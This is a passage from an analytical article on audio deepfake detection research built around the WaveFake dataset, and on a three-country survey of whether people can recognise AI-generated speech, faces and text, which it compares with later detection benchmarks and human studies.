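RawNet2 became too specialised when trained on a single vocoder. The version trained on MelGAN had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.001 on MelGAN and 0.525 on HiFi-GAN. More varied training data helped, and the best RawNet2 then beat the best mixture model, with an average EER of 0.040 compared with 0.058.

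The paper concludes that neural networks performed better overall, but its results only partly support this. When trained on all but one vocoder, RawNet2 had the lower average EER in only three of seven cases, and its mean across all seven was about 0.126, against 0.067 for the mixture models. Its performance also depended heavily on which vocoder was left out. It made almost no errors on the Japanese clips when MelGAN was missing, but its EER on the same clips was above 0.98 when the larger MelGAN was missing. A user can't know in advance which training set will work well, so the steadier mixture models may be the better choice even if their best average is slightly worse.

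The simulated phone call supports the same conclusion. On the three sets in this test, the RawNet2 version with the best average had error rates of at most 0.019 before the simulation and between 0.065 and 0.159 with it. Other RawNet2 versions did far worse. The mixture models had error rates of 0.003 or less in 20 of 21 results. The remaining result was 0.006, which the paper's text does not account for.

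However, the mixture models did better on the simulated calls than on clean recordings, where their EER on the same sets had reached 0.220. It is odd for a detector to improve when the sound gets worse, and the paper doesn't explain why this happened, so the result is weak evidence that these models would work on real calls.

Frank and Schönherr acknowledge that they had no recordings from actual fraud and that the English data contains only one speaker. They also left tests with background noise, room echo and adversarial examples to others.

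### The argument for publishing

Research on detecting fakes can also help people who make them, but Frank and Schönherr argued that keeping it secret mostly harms defenders, because attackers eventually adapt to any defence. They cited Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. They also pointed to Google's Project Zero, which reports software flaws to the vendor privately and publishes the details after 90 days.

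The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a published detector has no secret key, so anyone with a copy can keep altering a fake until the detector accepts it. The comparison with software flaws is better, since other researchers can find weaknesses in a public detector and improve it. But a vendor can often repair a software flaw with one update, while a detector may need new training data to handle a new speech generator. The argument is stronger for publishing research and data than for publishing the exact detector a bank relies on.

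### WaveFake and current voice cloning

WaveFake soon became a standard test. Kawa and colleagues trained detectors on samples from all its generators and reached equal error rates of 0.0014 with LCNN, an existing network, and 0.0015 with their own smaller one, both using linear-frequency coefficients. RawNet2's rate was 0.046. WaveFake was thus nearly solved by 2022 for detectors trained on all its generators. *WaveFake-Extension* (2024) added 39,300 clips from two newer vocoders. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) used WaveFake only to test detectors trained on other data.

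Speech generators have changed since 2021, and current systems can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Some still produce a Mel spectrogram first, while others produce a sequence of discrete audio codes (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*). Vocoders are still in use. For example, XTTSv2, a popular cloning model, uses HiFi-GAN.

Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) report the most direct test of WaveFake as training data in *EchoFake*. They trained three detectors on WaveFake and tested them on speech from five recent cloning systems. AASIST, a network that works on raw sound, had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.378. The other two did worse than guessing, which would give an EER of 0.5: RawNet2, which also works on raw sound, scored 0.562, and a detector built on Wav2Vec2, a large model pretrained on speech, scored 0.555.

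This test was unusually hard. Two thirds of the "fakes" were replays, recordings that the team had played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, and half of those replays were of real speech. Detectors trained on ASVspoof data also did badly, with equal error rates between 0.429 and 0.463.

In a second test in the same paper, on internet clips of celebrities, the Wav2Vec2 detector had an EER of 0.112 after training on ASVspoof 2019 and 0.494 after training on WaveFake. A likely reason is that WaveFake has only two speakers, so a large network can learn the peculiarities of their voices and recording conditions instead of general signs of fakery.

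Detectors trained on newer data still do poorly on clips from social media. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, collected real and fake clips of 180 public figures from seven platforms, in 14 languages. All eleven detectors they tested had equal error rates (EERs) between 0.40 and 0.50, including one that had reached 0.0015 on ASVspoof 2019. They then trained one design separately on each of eight data sets (WaveFake was not among them), and the best EER was 0.277.

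Performance also varies widely between generators. In *RVCBench* (2026), AASIST had an EER of zero on one cloning model and 0.617 on another. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) tested detectors on a generator that creates a voice from a photograph of a face. Those trained on older vocoder-based fakes failed. Further training fixed this quickly but often made them worse on other unfamiliar generators.

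Commercial detectors score much higher on a leaderboard run by the speech-testing company Podonos. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports that 13 of 28 systems were at least 95% accurate in October 2026, while ten open-source detectors scored between 48% and 70%. Podonos measures accuracy at each system's own threshold instead of the equal error rate (EER), because a detector in use needs a fixed threshold.

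Selvarajan and colleagues work for the top-ranked vendor, whose two models scored 99.93%. Podonos keeps the labels secret, which makes the ranking more credible than a vendor's own test. But all the clips are in English, and the real ones come from three public collections, including LJSPEECH, so some detectors may have been trained on those voices. Podonos has prepared telephone versions of the test but has not published results for them.

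## Testing whether people can recognise AI-generated media, 2022 to 2024

Frank's detectors look for traces that people tend to miss. He and seven co-authors then measured how often generated media fool people. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China about speech, faces and news articles. Earlier studies had mostly tested one kind of media, often on small samples. The team preregistered the survey by filing its design and analysis plan before collecting any answers.

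Frank and colleagues published the final version at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. Frank had moved to Meta by then, and Schönherr and Holz presented the results in San Francisco that May, according to Koltermann's CISPA press release *New results in AI research* (2024).

### How the survey worked

The panel company Kantar recruited about 1,000 people in each country between June and September 2022. Each person judged either 30 audio clips, 30 short news articles or 32 faces. They rated every item from -3 ("definitely non-human") to +3 ("definitely human"), with 0 for unsure. Half the items were fakes. Participants knew the set was mixed, but not in what proportion.

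The team then dropped people who had taken unusually little or much time and people who had given every item the same rating. That left 2,609: 822 in the United States, 875 in Germany and 912 in China. (The press releases from Bochum and CISPA give 922 for China, which doesn't fit the total.)

For the fake speech, the team paired Tacotron 2 with the vocoder HiFi-GAN, using separately trained versions for each language. The fake articles came from GPT-3 Davinci, a large language model from OpenAI. The team gave it two complete articles as examples, then the headline and summary of another real article, and it generated the body. The real articles came from a major news organisation in each country, such as National Public Radio in the United States.

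The fake faces were generated by StyleGAN2, a successor to the GAN that Frank had studied in 2020. They came from a collection by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, who had checked by hand that the pictures had plain backgrounds and no obvious flaws, and had paired each with a similar photograph. The survey therefore tested people on StyleGAN2's better images, which a careful forger would also use.

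### Accuracy close to guessing

Guessing would be right half the time, and most of the nine averages are within a few points of that.

| Average accuracy | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 50.57% | 59.15% | 51.73% |
| Images | 48.58% | 45.90% | 49.93% |
| Text | 51.50% | 54.48% | 52.45% |

German audio is the clear exception. The team thought the German fakes sounded noisier and more "robotic" than the others, but this was only an impression. A fault in the questionnaire is a less likely cause, because the questions were almost the same for all media and nothing similar appeared in the other results.

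Fake audio was easier to detect than fake text, although the researchers had predicted before the survey that text would be the least convincing kind of fake. They suggest that generating speech is harder because a speech generator must reproduce an exact sentence with believable pitch and rhythm, while a language model can continue a headline in many acceptable ways. GPT-3 was also far larger than the speech models.

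An accuracy near 50% can hide a strong habit of answering one way. If *H* is the share of real items that people call human, and *F* the share of fakes that they call human, then with equal numbers of each:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{H+(1-F)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{H-F}{2}$$

American participants called 74.23% of the real faces human, but also 77.70% of the generated ones, so they were wrong about most of the generated faces. The formula gives an accuracy of 48.3%, close to the published figure. Someone who called three quarters of the faces human at random would get 50%.

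Only the gap between how often people call real media human and how often they call fakes human shows whether they can tell the two apart. German participants called 70.86% of real faces and 78.64% of fake ones human, a gap of almost eight points in the wrong direction. They may have noticed some difference and misread it rather than guessed. Chinese participants called about 61% of both kinds human. They were much more suspicious than the Americans, but their accuracy was almost the same.

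### Which people did better

To find out who was good at the task, Frank and colleagues used a regression, a model that estimates how each factor changes the chance of a correct answer. In simplified form it is:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_{\text{country}}+\delta_{\text{education}}+\delta_{\text{age}}+\delta_{\text{time}}\,t+\beta x$$

In this equation, *p* is the probability that a person labels an item correctly, *t* is the typical time that person took per item, and *x* is a trait such as trust. The first four terms adjust for background and speed, though the text model does not include education. A positive *β* means people with more of the trait were right more often. The team added one trait at a time and estimated its effect separately for real and generated media.

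People with more general trust in others were better at recognising real media and worse at recognising fakes, across all three kinds of media. For each standard deviation of trust, *β* was 0.11 for real faces and -0.11 for fake ones. As a rough illustration, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust from the American averages would raise accuracy on real faces from 74.2% to 76.3% and lower it on fake ones from 22.3% to 20.5%. Overall accuracy would change by about a tenth of a percentage point.

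By contrast, people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles whose tempting first answer is wrong, caught more fakes but also rejected more real media. People who were better at telling the two apart should do better on both, so this looks more like a difference in suspicion, meaning how readily someone answers "machine" when the evidence is weak. The researchers noticed that the two effects counteract each other and attributed this to guessing. In their abstract, they stress that trust and reflection "significantly" influence people's decisions, which is true but easy to misread as a finding about ability.

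Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with deepfakes caught more fake images and texts, but also doubted more real ones. With audio, they caught fewer fakes and doubted fewer real recordings, and the estimated effects were the largest for any trait. The paper gives no reason for this.

The results for political values are also mixed, and the paper contradicts itself about them. The discussion section states that people with more materialistic values did worse on fake faces, but the results section and the underlying numbers show that they did better.

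Age had a clear effect only for German audio, where the model's estimate fell from 68.58% for the youngest group to 50.99% for the oldest. The other age trends the team mentions amount to about three percentage points. Education made little difference anywhere. The researchers concluded that such factors matter only while fakes still have flaws that some people notice. One unusual set of recordings is weak evidence for a general rule, although a later study of faces is consistent with it.

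### How far the results apply

Participants in the survey saw every item without context. In ordinary life, a face comes with a profile and perhaps a request for money, which can expose a fake or make it more convincing. Participants also knew that some items were fake. Frank and colleagues suspect that people who had not been warned would do worse. Such people would probably at least catch fewer fakes, because they would have less reason to be suspicious.

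The speech clips were excerpts from literature, so the survey could not show whether people would fall for the kind of fraud that worries security researchers, in which a cloned voice poses as a listener's boss or daughter. Most people in the audio group also didn't say what device they had used, which matters because a flaw that is obvious through headphones may be inaudible on a phone.

The word "representative" in the title is too strong, especially for China. Only 23 of the 912 Chinese participants were 65 or older, about eight for each kind of media, while each of the other countries had more than 200 participants in that age group. Two thirds of the Chinese sample had a high level of education. The team acknowledges that it missed some quotas and argues that internet users are the people most likely to encounter generated media. Its model adjusts for age and education, but with so few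 older Chinese participants, no adjustment can show much about that group.

The researchers also warned that their conclusions have "an expiration date". The shift from GANs to diffusion models had already made the study's faces outdated when the paper appeared.

### Later tests of images

Two reviews of the wider research found similar average accuracy but drew different conclusions. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *As good as chance*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.54%. The margin of error ran from 48.87% to 62.10%, so they could not rule out guessing. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies of faces, found an average of 56.1%, and concluded that people do better than chance. Whichever conclusion is right, a person with 56% accuracy is of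 little practical use as a detector.

Accuracy also varies widely between generators, which the averages do not show. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, which Holz co-wrote, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators. When participants judged single images before any training, they were right about 57% of the time in the StyleGAN2 group, 78% in the GPT-5 group and 89% in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 group. Faces from the two newer generators were easier to recognise. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion often making people look too polished, which untrained viewers notice at once, while StyleGAN2's mistakes are small and local.

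In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) found even higher accuracy, with 1,664 participants averaging 85.2% on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. However, two thirds of the pictures in the pool were fakes. If the test drew on the pool evenly, somebody who called everything AI would have scored about 67%, so the result is less impressive than it would be in Frank's survey. Accuracy fell with age, by about six percentage points per decade on phones and two on computers. Frank's team would predict such a decline for fakes with noticeable flaws.

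Fake pictures may still be a danger despite these results. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, selected difficult pictures from Midjourney, and 165 people averaged only 54% accuracy. A forger can also select difficult pictures, or ask a generator for a less flattering face. The two studies with high scores used generators from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are harder for automatic detectors, at least.

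### Later tests of speech, text and video

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), Müller and Choong repeated a 2021 listening game with 1,768 players and 138 speech generators. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech but no worse at hearing the flaws in fakes.

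The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. More suspicion alone would have led players to catch more fakes, but they caught slightly fewer. More likely, suspicion rose while the fakes improved, and the two changes roughly cancelled out in the score for fakes. Players scored lowest on fakes from commercial services, at 61.3%. They had chosen to take part in an online game, so they may have been better at the task than the public.

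Sun and colleagues describe experiments by Barrington and others (2025) that tested whether a cloned voice sounds like a particular person, which neither the game nor Frank's survey did. Listeners thought a cloned voice and the original were the same speaker about 80% of the time, and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time.

Research on text gives the clearest evidence that some people can recognise AI-generated media, although most readers do badly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was between 50% and 52%. But people who use language models for writing every day can identify AI-written non-fiction accurately and point to the words that gave it away. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) also describes such users as accurate and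 robust detectors.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those who were told the right answer after each pair became more accurate and better at judging how far to trust their own answers. Frank's survey asked people how well they knew deepfakes, which is a poor measure of practice with feedback.

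Frank's survey left out video. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested it with silent five-second clips of people speaking in public, some real and some made by seven generators from 2025 and 2026. The viewers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the fakes. They called the other 24% of real clips fake, so they were more than twice as likely to call a clip fake when it was fake as when it was real. The 52.6% should be compared with that 24%, not with 50%, as Shykula and colleagues do when they call it "near chance". The average recognition rate for real and fake clips is about 64%, better than in any part of Frank's survey. *Synthetic Realities* (2026), a smaller test with 87 people and other kinds of footage, reports 60%.

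Detection rates again varied widely around the average. Viewers identified 76.5% of clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 as fake, but only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3, a free generator, made by animating the first frame of a real video. They called real clips fake about as often, so they effectively could not tell the LTX clips from real ones.

Nearly all this research, including Frank's survey, tests individuals who judge isolated items. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines a Reddit forum whose members discuss suspicious media together. Such discussion restores some of the context that an experiment removes, but a forum cannot help someone who has to decide during a phone call.

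### Living with generative AI

The survey's conclusion, which Frank shares with seven co-authors, is the fullest statement of policy views under his name. Frank and colleagues write that "perfect technical detection seems unattainable", and that research should therefore ask how to live with generative AI instead of how to avoid it. They want to know how context changes people's reactions and which uses people accept, giving product-review summaries, news articles and therapy chatbots as examples. They also want lawmakers to regulate generated media before harm occurs, using evidence about human perception and values.

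The survey supports only part of this. It shows that people could not reliably recognise media made by the generators of 2022. It did not test any automatic detector, so the remark about technical detection relies on other research, and it did not ask participants which uses they would accept. The paper proposes no particular law. Its conclusion that generated media "are indistinguishable from real media" is stronger than the German audio result allows. Holz was more careful when he told Koltermann that the task was "difficult, although not yet impossible".

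This is in some tension with an earlier passage of the same paper, where the researchers take people's guessing as a reason for more research into automatic detection. The two positions are compatible if the aim is a useful but imperfect detector. A platform could use one to find suspicious material even if it missed many fakes. But somebody would then have to decide about the doubtful cases, and the survey suggests that an ordinary user can't. Schönherr described automatic detection to Koltermann as a "race against time" and said that it ultimately depends on human judgement.

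According to CASA's *New Findings from AI Research* (2024), the team also wanted people's media literacy to improve. But in the team's own data, people who scored higher on parts of a media literacy scale often did better on real items and worse on fakes, or the reverse. A training experiment by Guo and colleagues had more promising results. A short course on the flaws of one generator raised accuracy on single GPT-5 images from 82.0% to 93.9%, and five months later the researchers found no significant decline for any generator. A general course was less useful, and for Stable Diffusion 3.5 it lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 81.2% because people began to reject real photographs. Outside an experiment, though, people seldom know which generator to look for.
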